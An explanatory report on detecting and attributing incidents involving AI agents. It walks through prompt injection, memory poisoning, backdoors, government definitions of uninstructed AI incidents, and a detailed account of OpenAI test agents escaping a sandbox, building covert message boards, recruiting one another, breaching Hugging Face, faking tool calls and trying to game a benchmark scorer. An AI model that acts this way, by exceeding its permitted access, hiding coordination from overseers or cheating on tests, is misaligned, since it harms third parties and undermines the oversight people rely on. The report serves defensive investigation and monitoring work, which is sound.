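# Indicators of compromise for AI agents: telling outside attackers, trusted insiders and misbehaving AI apart

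## What is an indicator of compromise when the suspect is an AI agent?

An indicator of compromise is evidence, such as a known malicious file or internet address, that someone has broken into a computer system. Security teams collect these indicators, share them and search their own records for matches. AI agents complicate this practice because they can do serious harm on a system that nobody has broken into. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, credentials and memory, so it can take actions as well as answer questions.

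Suppose a company uses such an agent to fix bugs in its software. A monitoring system alerts staff that the agent has pushed a private repository, containing the source code of an unreleased product, to a code-hosting account that nobody at the company recognises. The agent had permission to read the repository and to push code, and the login used the agent's own valid key.

There are three suspects. An outside attacker is someone without authorised access who attacks an agent or steers it, perhaps by planting instructions in a bug report that the agent will read. A trusted insider is a person who misuses authorised access to an agent, its configuration or its training. For example, a developer leaving for a competitor could have asked the agent to make the copy. The third suspect is the AI itself, through uninstructed misbehaviour, which is harmful or out-of-scope action that neither its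 operator nor an adversary directed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recounts a prominent case, the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI platform Hugging Face. All three suspects have to be weighed against malfunction, which is harm from a bug, a wrong setting or an honest error, such as a mistyped account name that would produce the same alert.

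### The parts of an agent

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), divides an agent into the model, the guardrails around it, the harness and the tools. It also helps investigators to list credentials and memory separately.

The model is the trained network, which reads and writes text but cannot act on other systems by itself. The harness is the software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. When the model writes a request to run a command, the harness runs the command and returns the result to the model as text. Tools are the functions the model can request, such as searching files, opening web pages or pushing code. Credentials are the keys and tokens that make outside services accept those actions. Memory is whatever the harness stores from earlier steps or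 sessions and shows to the model again.

Because the model takes in everything as text, it can't reliably separate instructions it should obey from material it should only process. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In the Forum's example, a stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions for an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them. The attack needs an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". The coding agent in the alert meets all three conditions, since it reads private code, reads bug reports from strangers and can push to the outside world.

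Attackers can also poison an agent's memory, which is harder to trace because the agent may keep acting on a false note long after the original source is gone. According to the Forum, a compromised tool can both run malicious code and return text that works as an injection. The model itself can also be backdoored, meaning someone has trained or altered it to behave differently when it meets a chosen trigger.

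An insider can reach the same parts with their authorised access. The Forum calls an agent working inside an organisation an "insider threat", but in this report an insider is always a person.

| Part | Outside attacker | Trusted insider | AI without instruction | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Plants a backdoor in training data or published weights | Alters the training or swaps the model | Chooses a step outside the task | Misreads the task |
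| Harness | Exploits a flaw in the software | Edits the standing instructions or turns off a check | Changes its own settings | Bug or wrong default |
| Tools | Compromises a tool the agent relies on | Connects a tool the job does not need | Puts a permitted tool to a use the task did not call for | Tool sends data to the wrong place |
| Credentials | Steals the agent's key | Grants the agent excessive access | Uses a key it came across while working | Old key still has broad access |
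| Memory | Slips in a false note | Leaves an instruction for later sessions | Stores notes that carry the conduct forward | Note is out of date |

Stolen credentials deserve particular attention because the agent may have done nothing at all. An investigator can tell from the code-hosting site only that someone holding the agent's key pushed the repository. Theft is also a likely route of attack. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathers the views of 23 experts on how to report agent incidents, cites earlier research in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on a model. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of attackers' habits now that agents with broad access are common.

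### Why the classic indicators fall short

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI governance group Arcadia Impact, lists the usual indicators of compromise as hashes of malicious files, suspicious IP addresses, odd domain requests and known attack payloads. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If a file on a company laptop has the same hash as known malware, the laptop has a problem, whatever its owner was doing that day. Addresses and domains work in the same way: software checks them against a list of known bad entries, without considering context.

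That comparison flags almost nothing in the alert. The company's ordinary version-control software pushed the code, the domain belongs to a popular hosting site that the company's developers visit every day, and the key is genuine. Only the destination account is strange, and if it is new, no list will contain it yet.

Bollinger and colleagues point out that an AI already working inside an organisation skips the early stages of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, because it has legitimate access from the start. Those stages cover reconnaissance, gathering resources and first entering a network. One of the 14 practitioners and researchers the team interviewed added that agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each deployment, which leaves no shared signature to look for. Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards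 and Technology (NIST) also warned that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The old indicators are still useful in some cases. If a thief took the agent's key, the push may have come from an address the company has never seen, which an ordinary login alert would catch. A malicious software package still has a hash that defenders can check. The old indicators are less helpful when the agent itself did the work with its own permissions, which can happen under all four explanations.

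### Permitted actions that do not fit the task

An indicator of behaviour is a pattern of actions that is suspicious in its context even when each action is permitted. According to Bollinger and colleagues, an analyst uses an indicator of compromise to judge whether a file is malicious, and an indicator of behaviour to judge whether authorised actions are "proportionate and appropriate for the assigned task". Permissions and tasks are easy to confuse because a company usually grants permissions once but assigns tasks throughout the day. The Eurasia Review op-ed *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order.

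To make this more exact, Bollinger and colleagues borrow a formula from work by Voudouris and others on the evaluation of AI systems:

p(v | π, θ)

The expression gives the probability of the behaviour of interest, v, given the context that an observer can see, π, and the system's hidden properties, θ, such as what it is really optimising for. In a laboratory, a researcher keeps the system fixed, varies the context and watches how the probability changes. A defender cannot run that experiment on a live system and has to rely on the changes in context that occur during ordinary work. The study gives the example of an authorised data backup, which is routine during business hours but should raise an alarm if it runs at three in the morning and goes to an external server. For the coding agent, pushing a repository to the company's own account at the end of a release is normal work, but pushing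 it to a stranger's account in the middle of a bug fix would be abnormal.

The formula runs from hidden properties to behaviour, whereas an investigator has to go the other way, from behaviour to cause. Bayes' rule supplies the reversal. With c for the cause,

p(c | v, π) ∝ p(v | π, c) × p(c | π)

How strongly we should suspect a cause depends on how probable the cause was beforehand and how probable the evidence would be if that cause were true. A sign can therefore be strong evidence that something is wrong without helping to show who did it. For example, the push to an unknown account could come from a hijacked agent, an agent following a thieving employee's orders, a misbehaving agent or an agent with a bad setting. An instruction in a bug report to push code to that account points strongly to prompt injection, because it would be far less probable under any other cause.

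The relevant pattern is often spread over many steps, each of which may look harmless alone. Pustozerova and colleagues stress that an incident with an older AI system might involve only one input and one output, while an agent's incident unfolds across reasoning, tool calls, memory reads and responses from other systems.

A case from December 2025 shows both the appeal and the limits of behavioural indicators. Bollinger and colleagues, relying on reporting in *The Guardian*, describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on during a routine task. A 13-hour outage followed, and by their account no standard security alarm went off. Comparing the action with the task would have had a good chance of flagging it, since routine maintenance seldom requires deleting everything. Their explanation of the cause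 varies between chapters. In one, the deletion is the agent's own decision; in another, citing the same newspaper, they blame an AWS outage on developers who let agents push code without review. The agent's action was plainly out of proportion to its task, but that did not settle whether the event was misbehaviour or malfunction.

Noticing a change in an agent's behaviour requires a record of its normal behaviour across sessions, and current frameworks for deploying agents do not meet that requirement, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The survey also says that a dormant backdoor in a model's weights produces no anomaly to detect until its trigger appears. Even then, monitoring cannot tell the triggered response from intended behaviour unless the defender already knows the trigger. In June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging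 Face intrusion, Bollinger and colleagues called their own frameworks exploratory and said that nobody had validated them against real incidents.

### What counts as "uninstructed"

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) officially defined misconduct by the AI itself in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's term for AI, which a recent executive order told agencies to use, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are voluntary and primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

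In this document, an SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. Those policies may be explicit or implicit, so the coding agent's actions could still count even if nobody at the company had told it to keep the source code away from strangers. An incident does not require harm to anyone outside the organisation. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

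The definition depends on the word "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. The most important distinction for the alert is in a footnote, which counts an action as instructed if an adversarial prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model led to it. The agencies do not treat such an action as the primary cause of a control incident. The footnote doesn't explain why, but presumably the reason is that in both cases a person chose the outcome and the agent carried it out. That person either wrote the instruction into a document or, possibly months earlier, built it into the model. If an insider orders the copy, the action also counts as instructed, whether one regards that employee as the operator or as an adversary.

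The test is about where the agent's direction came from, not its motive. That seems wise, because an instruction is usually text that somebody can find. One expert in the Bollinger study said that goals cannot be detected and only behaviour can be observed. Another doubted whether science has established that current AI systems have goals in the human sense.

Investigators can call the push "uninstructed" only after ruling out an instruction in the user's requests, the configuration, the memory and everything the agent read. They also have to rule out a backdoor, which may be impossible without knowing the trigger. An analyst who uses the term on the first day of an investigation is therefore guessing.

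The border with malfunction is also less clear than the border with attack. Suppose the agent mistyped the account name. No one told it to, and the push broke an implicit policy, so if the harm was significant, the definition seems to cover what most people would call a mistake. If an administrator had instead entered the wrong account in the settings, the agent would have done what its operator directed, and the problem would be a bad configuration, not a control incident. Older schemes did not separate these cases. Slides that In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor for the US intelligence agencies, prepared for the NIST workshop put "unauthorized decisions" and "user error" together under unintentional failures, with backdoors and data poisoning under intentional ones. NIST may keep a broad grouping too. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the institute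 is considering separate guidance for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and for "misuse, malfunction, or other unintended actions".

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate law or security policy. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while the target of a cybersecurity incident is information or a system of any kind. Earlier government work on AI concentrated on AI as the target. SecurityWeek reported that a 2024 CISA exercise, for example, dealt with incidents that put at risk an AI system, other systems it enabled or created, or the information stored on them. The two categories can overlap. An agent that breaks into another company's servers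 without being told to has caused a control incident at its operator and a cybersecurity incident at the other company. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may have caused only a control incident.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the definition leaves out injected and backdoored agents, and that the guidance neglects the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Its author co-founded a security vendor and may have a commercial interest in the argument. The complaint about tokens has practical merit, since the push in the alert depended on a key. The complaint about the definition is weaker, because a hijacked agent that leaks source code still meets the older definition of a cybersecurity incident.

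### Why the cause changes the response

Whatever the explanation, the company will want to start by stopping the session, revoking the key and saving the evidence before anything overwrites it. Saving the evidence is urgent because an agent may act differently under similar conditions, so investigators cannot count on replaying the event.

After that, the response depends on who caused the incident. If it was an outside attacker, responders have to close off the way in, which may mean deleting the poisoned bug report, cleaning the agent's memory and checking whether other agents read the same text. Participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can reach many connected services. If it was an insider, the organization has to investigate a person, with lawyers and the personnel department involved. Shutting down the agent does little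 good if the employee keeps the same access by other means.

If the AI acted without instruction, the problem may be in the model, and every other copy has the same weights. The federal practices, as summarized in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, therefore include pausing similar agents and investigating whether they were involved or had parallel control failures. If the incident happened during training, the practices also include recovering in a way that does not reinforce the conduct that caused it. A malfunction, by contrast, might need only a corrected setting.

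A wrong diagnosis can lead a company to disrupt its own work without fixing the problem. If it mistakes misbehaviour for an intrusion, it may change every password and then give the new ones to the same model. If it mistakes a prompt injection for misbehaviour, it may halt all its agents but leave the malicious instructions in a bug report, where the next agent will read them.

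## What warning signs came before and during the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. They spent about two and a half days inside its production systems, ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its staff had seen the first of these signals more than six weeks before the break-in.

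The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent is given a software vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI ran the tasks in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, without its usual safeguards against hacking so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents could still install software packages from Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Many agents shared one login to it. Every warning sign that OpenAI's staff noticed was connected to that server in some way.

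The table counts from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first returned internal configuration data to an agent.

| Date (2026) | Sign | Who saw it | Time from first breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents' notes on the package server, disallowed internet access | One OpenAI team | 6½ weeks before |
| 27 June | Port sweep | OpenAI's on-call responders | 2 weeks before |
| 4–5 July | Outage, then an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI's incident responders | 6 days before |
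| By 13 July | Several anomalies in production systems | Hugging Face | 2 days after |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI's incident responders | 8 days after |

### Notes on a package server

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it wrote a file to the package server with the message "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents probing the same server found notes like this one and began leaving their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The shared login already let the agents write files, so only the content of the notes was odd. A package server does not normally hold requests for help with a task.

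The warning signs began on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The spreadsheet task depended on linked documents, which the agent could not open because it had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a workaround, tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, and left a file there in the process.

By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was, how it interpreted what it saw or whom it told. Both behaviours would matter in July, but the information does not seem to have been shared widely. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board on 5 July.

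Agents also left traces at Hugging Face on 26 May. They found six access tokens that users had exposed publicly, used them to create a repository, and set up a small relay program on the company's hosting service. OpenAI says this activity came from an unrelated workload and has no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion. To Hugging Face, it presumably looked like customers using their own accounts.

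### A port sweep and an outage

On 27 June, a security tool at OpenAI flagged a port sweep, a systematic check of which network services on other machines will answer. Intruders often do this early in a break-in. Responders correctly traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

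OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. A likely reason is that an agent in a hacking test might be expected to run a port sweep, which made the sweep weak evidence that anything was wrong. The message board was much stronger evidence, because OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another and no ExploitGym task required them to communicate. The responders knew about both, but the decision to carry on makes sense only as a response to the sweep.

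They may not have known that, on the evening before the alert, agents had obtained administrator rights on the package server and created their own accounts. The agents kept that access for more than a week.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. When responders investigated the next day, they found an unauthorised persistent user account, unauthorised repositories, plugins that could run commands and altered settings. They recognised from these that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the server. The outage alone would have looked like a malfunction. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then brought up a rebuilt server without the shared login, blocked the vulnerable paths and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI believed it had solved the problem, according to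 Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and evaluations resumed on 7 July.

This was a sound response to an outside attacker, who would have to find another way in, but the intruders were OpenAI's own models, and the company put them back to work on the same tasks. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. By that afternoon they had a new message board, which used a different mechanism. Wiping the server had removed the earlier notes but not whatever the model had learned from them. OpenAI says that the research model behind most of this activity was in training while the first board and the internet access existed, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made this use of the package server more obvious.

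A small sign also came on 6 July, between the rebuild and the restart, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI lists them in its chronology but does not say whether anyone noticed them at the time. It reports no alerts between 7 and 19 July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face uses a language model to help separate real signals from daily noise in its security records. That system connected several anomalies and flagged a compromise. By then the agents had been moving through the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

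Three days later, Hugging Face published its findings. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an outside attack in which an "actor" got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters. The company correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. It did not know which model was involved and considered two possibilities, a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Either would normally mean that someone with hostile intentions was directing the agent. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The disclosure does not mention the possibility that the agent had escaped from an AI developer's test, and on 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still reported no known culprit.

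It would be unfair to call this a mistake in the analysis, because a criminal's agents could have left much the same trail. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that any defender is familiar with exposed credentials combined with previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face was also right that it had suffered a cybersecurity incident, whatever the cause. The part in which the AI acted without instructions had taken place on OpenAI's network, where Hugging Face could not see it.

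On 27 July, after OpenAI had admitted its role, Hugging Face published a technical timeline. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes its main figures in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It worked from logs the agent had left on an outside code sandbox that it had used as a base.

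noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Sandbox escape and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, clean-up |

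The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July, so the company's internal sensors had no intrusion to detect during about the first 28% of the recovered actions. Without the logs from the outside sandbox, the company's account of the incident would probably have been much shorter. The length of the incident also depends on where one starts counting. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face had to correct its wording on this point: the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside its infrastructure.

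Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the timeline, was struck that the agent had made every destructive call to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. In his view it "wasn't trying to break things". This is weak evidence of who was responsible, since a careful thief would also test a command before running it for real. Agents were also less cautious elsewhere. According to OpenAI's account, they created privileged workloads on Hugging Face's clusters and modified a private code repository.

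### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, the day after its disclosure, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that led responders to the source of the activity came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. OpenAI's security tool had detected unusual identity-related calls (requests about accounts and their access rights) from roles belonging to the internal package server. Responders linked the calls to an ExploitGym run. They began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created another administrator account.

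This activity was not part of the Hugging Face attack, and nothing about it pointed to Hugging Face. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, which OpenAI treats as a separate chain of events. OpenAI learned of the larger incident because it was investigating this one.

The investigators traced some of the agents' files to an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, they found credentials for Hugging Face among the files preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same storage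 account.

The three matches differed in strength. Two intruders can hold the same stolen key, especially if it has been exposed publicly, as the keys that first got the agents into Hugging Face had been. OpenAI therefore says that the credentials made a link "possible". The hostname alone might have meant that an unknown attacker was relaying traffic through OpenAI, just as OpenAI's agents were relaying theirs through someone else's sandbox. The staging account is harder to attribute to an unrelated attacker. To produce all three matches, such an attacker would have had to steal the same keys, pass through the same server and store its files in the same place during the same days.

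The keys, hostname and account name that linked the cases were classic indicators of compromise. They showed which system the activity had come from, but investigators needed OpenAI's internal records to learn why the agents had done it. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

### Why the agents did it

The first warning sign in OpenAI's review involves the tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been answered correctly by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If we adjust for the number of tasks in each group, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

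An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited with the specified vulnerability, which would be at least 270 tasks. If both figures are right, models must have passed some of the impossible tasks by an unintended route. The estimate could also be too high.

Participation on the message board also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of text a model may produce while working on a task. OpenAI attributes this to longer-running agents having more chances to probe their sandbox and find the board. It had also trained the main model to be persistent, so agents rarely gave up. This suggests an easy check for operators, who can see which tasks have never been solved and which sessions have run unusually long before any harm is done. Neither fact is suspicious alone, but together they identify the sessions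 in which an agent has the most reason to look for another way to complete its task.

The training records also contained warning signs. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. It found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing of the infrastructure had both increased in training runs that fed into the main model. In one such run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. A monitor that counted only how often agents communicated would have missed the change. OpenAI did monitor chains of thought before July, but concentrated on staff's use of coding agents and paid less attention to research workloads.

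The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. It reports that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in these experiments never joined the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part in it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with more safeguards.

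The agents recruited one another. One of them issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and its recruits often passed work on to others. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken such messages as instructions. Under the US government's definition, the attack would still seem to count as uninstructed, since the orders came from other agents. But an investigator with only one agent's record would see that it read a message on a shared server asking it to attack another company and complied, which is exactly what a prompt injection looks like. To tell the difference, the investigator would need to know who wrote the message. Wijk and colleagues could find that out only after OpenAI had given them the records of nearly all the agents on the board.

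### Two readings of motive

In a passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. OpenAI likewise describes agents that looked for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues disagree, saying the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

By then the agents no longer needed the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, with clues about how to get past that check. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had generated and received full marks.

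Wijk and colleagues probably have the better reading. Hugging Face worked mainly from a log of actions, and an agent that copies benchmark files could be looking for the answers or for clues to the scoring. Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other. The agents' private reasoning may not always be reliable, but here it matched the messages they sent each other and the work they chose to do. On both readings, the intrusion happened because the agents were trying to pass a test by means that nobody had authorised.

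The investigators are frank about the limits of their work:

- OpenAI set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July onwards. The notes of May and the alert of 19 July fall outside it.
- They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from about 1,300 traces, the ordered records of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results in one session. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the main model.
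- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.
- They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the traces contained tool calls that agents had faked, in what appeared to be small tests.
- There was far too much text for three people, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. This was one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

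METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI gave the team free use of roughly $400,000 worth of its models. The authors also say they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting. The counts of agents and messages are probably the most reliable part of the report, because they come from a dump of the board itself. The account of motive depends more on excerpts that an AI selected.

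### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI now runs automated monitors over chains of thought in training and evaluation as well as in its internal coding work. It claims if this system had been running at the time, it would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the models breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's claimed timing is plausible. Agents had reached the internet about 76 hours before the first breach and rebuilt their message board about 60 hours before it. They also wrote openly about what they were doing in their reasoning, where one described the board as a "covert mailbox among agents". A monitor that read such text promptly could have given warning a day earlier than OpenAI claimed.

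OpenAI makes the claim in one sentence, however, and publishes no data with it. It does not say what activity would have triggered the page, or give a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless sessions that a detector flags. That rate matters a great deal when tens of thousands of agents are reasoning about how to break into software because their task requires it. OpenAI also says that its retrospective reviews became better at finding this type of behaviour because it knew what had happened. If the present monitor benefited from the same lessons, its ability to catch this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a new one. The outside investigators did not test the claim because OpenAI's planned remedies were beyond their remit.

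The same caution applies to two related results, which are encouraging but come from OpenAI, the company whose safeguards are in question. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a second model reviewing risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it tested. It also found that the instructions and harness of its commercial coding product could cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline.

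The new escalation rules may matter more than the monitor, because even a perfect page would only have brought the matter to a person's attention, which had already happened on 27 June. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. In June the on-call staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

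That depends on someone rating the alert as severe. OpenAI is still developing its severity scale, but the proposed triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Responders found evidence of both on 27 June. The company also plans to specify which teams must take part in such a response and who has the authority to stop a run. This might have helped the people who saw the message board in May and June reach the leaders who had not heard of it in July.

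OpenAI is also setting a common baseline for recording identity, network and administrative activity across its research systems, placing more sensors on individual machines and building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once. It is adding canaries too. These are decoy files, credentials or addresses that no legitimate task needs, so any use of one raises an alarm. Canaries would have been well suited to catching these agents, which collected and tried whatever credentials they found. An alarm from a decoy key would also have been harder to dismiss as part of the test than a port sweep was.

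## Where does an agent leave evidence, and which records can be trusted?

Hugging Face could reconstruct what the July intruders did to its servers, but only OpenAI's records could show that nobody had told the intruders to do it. Many investigations of agents face the same difficulty because the evidence is spread over several records held by different organisations, and the agent writes one of those records itself and can sometimes alter others.

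Suppose Ana Ruiz, who works in sales, asks her company's agent when a customer's contract is due for renewal. The agent opens the customer's file and finds the date, but it also uploads the whole file to a sharing site that the company does not use. The agent runs on a company server and calls a model hosted by an outside provider. The entries below are invented examples of what each record would contain.

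| Layer | Entry | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "The account team needs a copy, so I'll upload the file." | Whether anyone asked for a copy, and whether this was the real reason |
| Harness trace | 14:02:09 read acme.pdf, 212 KB returned; 14:02:31 upload to files.example, success | Why the model requested the upload |
| Identity and credential log | 14:02:08 access token issued to sales-agent, acting for A. Ruiz | What the agent did with the token, and whether anyone else used it |
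| Host log | 14:02:31 agent process connected to an outside address | What led the process to connect |
| Network log | 14:02:31 company server sent 215 KB to files.example, encrypted | What the data was |
| Document store's log | 14:02:09 A. Ruiz downloaded acme.pdf | Where the file went next, and whether Ruiz knew |

The document store recorded a download but could not record the upload. The network log shows an upload, but encryption hides its contents. The harness trace connects the two events, and the sizes and times in the other logs support that connection. Comparing the times works only if the clocks agree, and Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical problems of reporting agent incidents. If the document store's clock ran half a minute fast, the file would appear to have left the company before the agent opened it.

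The sharing site also has a log, which would show the account that received the file. That could be the most useful entry, but the company would probably need the site's cooperation or a court order to see it.

To learn why the agent uploaded the file, investigators need its context, which is all the text in the model's input at that moment. This includes Ruiz's request, the standing instructions, anything from memory and the text of the customer file. If someone hid an instruction in the file, the harness trace should contain it, provided the harness stored what the tool returned and not only that the call succeeded. Pustozerova and colleagues want organisations to store the full context in a tamper-proof form, because manipulated text may be gone after the incident.

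Too much detail can also be a problem. Some agents use a computer as a person would, by moving a cursor and clicking. A host log may show only that the agent clicked on a certain part of a web page, when investigators need to know that it clicked the "approve" button. Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap and regard closing it as an open research problem.

### Could the agent have changed the record?

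A record deserves more trust if the agent didn't write it and had no access to where it is stored.

By that standard, chain of thought is the least trustworthy record, since the model writes all of it. The harness trace is more trustworthy because ordinary software writes it, but the model supplies the content of each request. An agent that can edit files on the same machine may also be able to edit the trace. Some of the July agents faked tool calls, so it is worth checking any important call against the log of the system it supposedly reached.

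Host logs can come from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which opens every file and starts every program. Bollinger and colleagues describe kernel records as resistant to tampering even if the agent tries to modify its own logging, which is true when the agent has ordinary rights. An agent with administrator rights may be able to turn the recording off, and the July agents gained such rights on OpenAI's package server.

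Machines other than the agent's own normally write the network log, the identity log and the log of the system the agent acts on. The op-ed in TechRadar therefore advises companies to keep that last log where the agent cannot reach it. All three logs are usually the best records for establishing what happened, though a genuine entry can still mislead. If an agent finds someone else's key and uses it, the log will correctly record the key but point to the key's owner instead of the agent.

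An investigator also has to consider who else could have changed a record. An administrator may be able to alter a log that the agent cannot, which matters if the suspect is an insider.

CISA treats logging systems as targets. In its August 2026 logging architecture, summarised in Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), the agency warns that compromising these systems can "blind detection" and "corrupt evidence". It also advises against letting a central search platform hold the only durable copy of an event, because the platform can remove details as it processes incoming data. In the example, a platform that reduced the harness trace to "2 tool calls, 0 errors" would have destroyed the best evidence.

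### How far can chain of thought be relied on?

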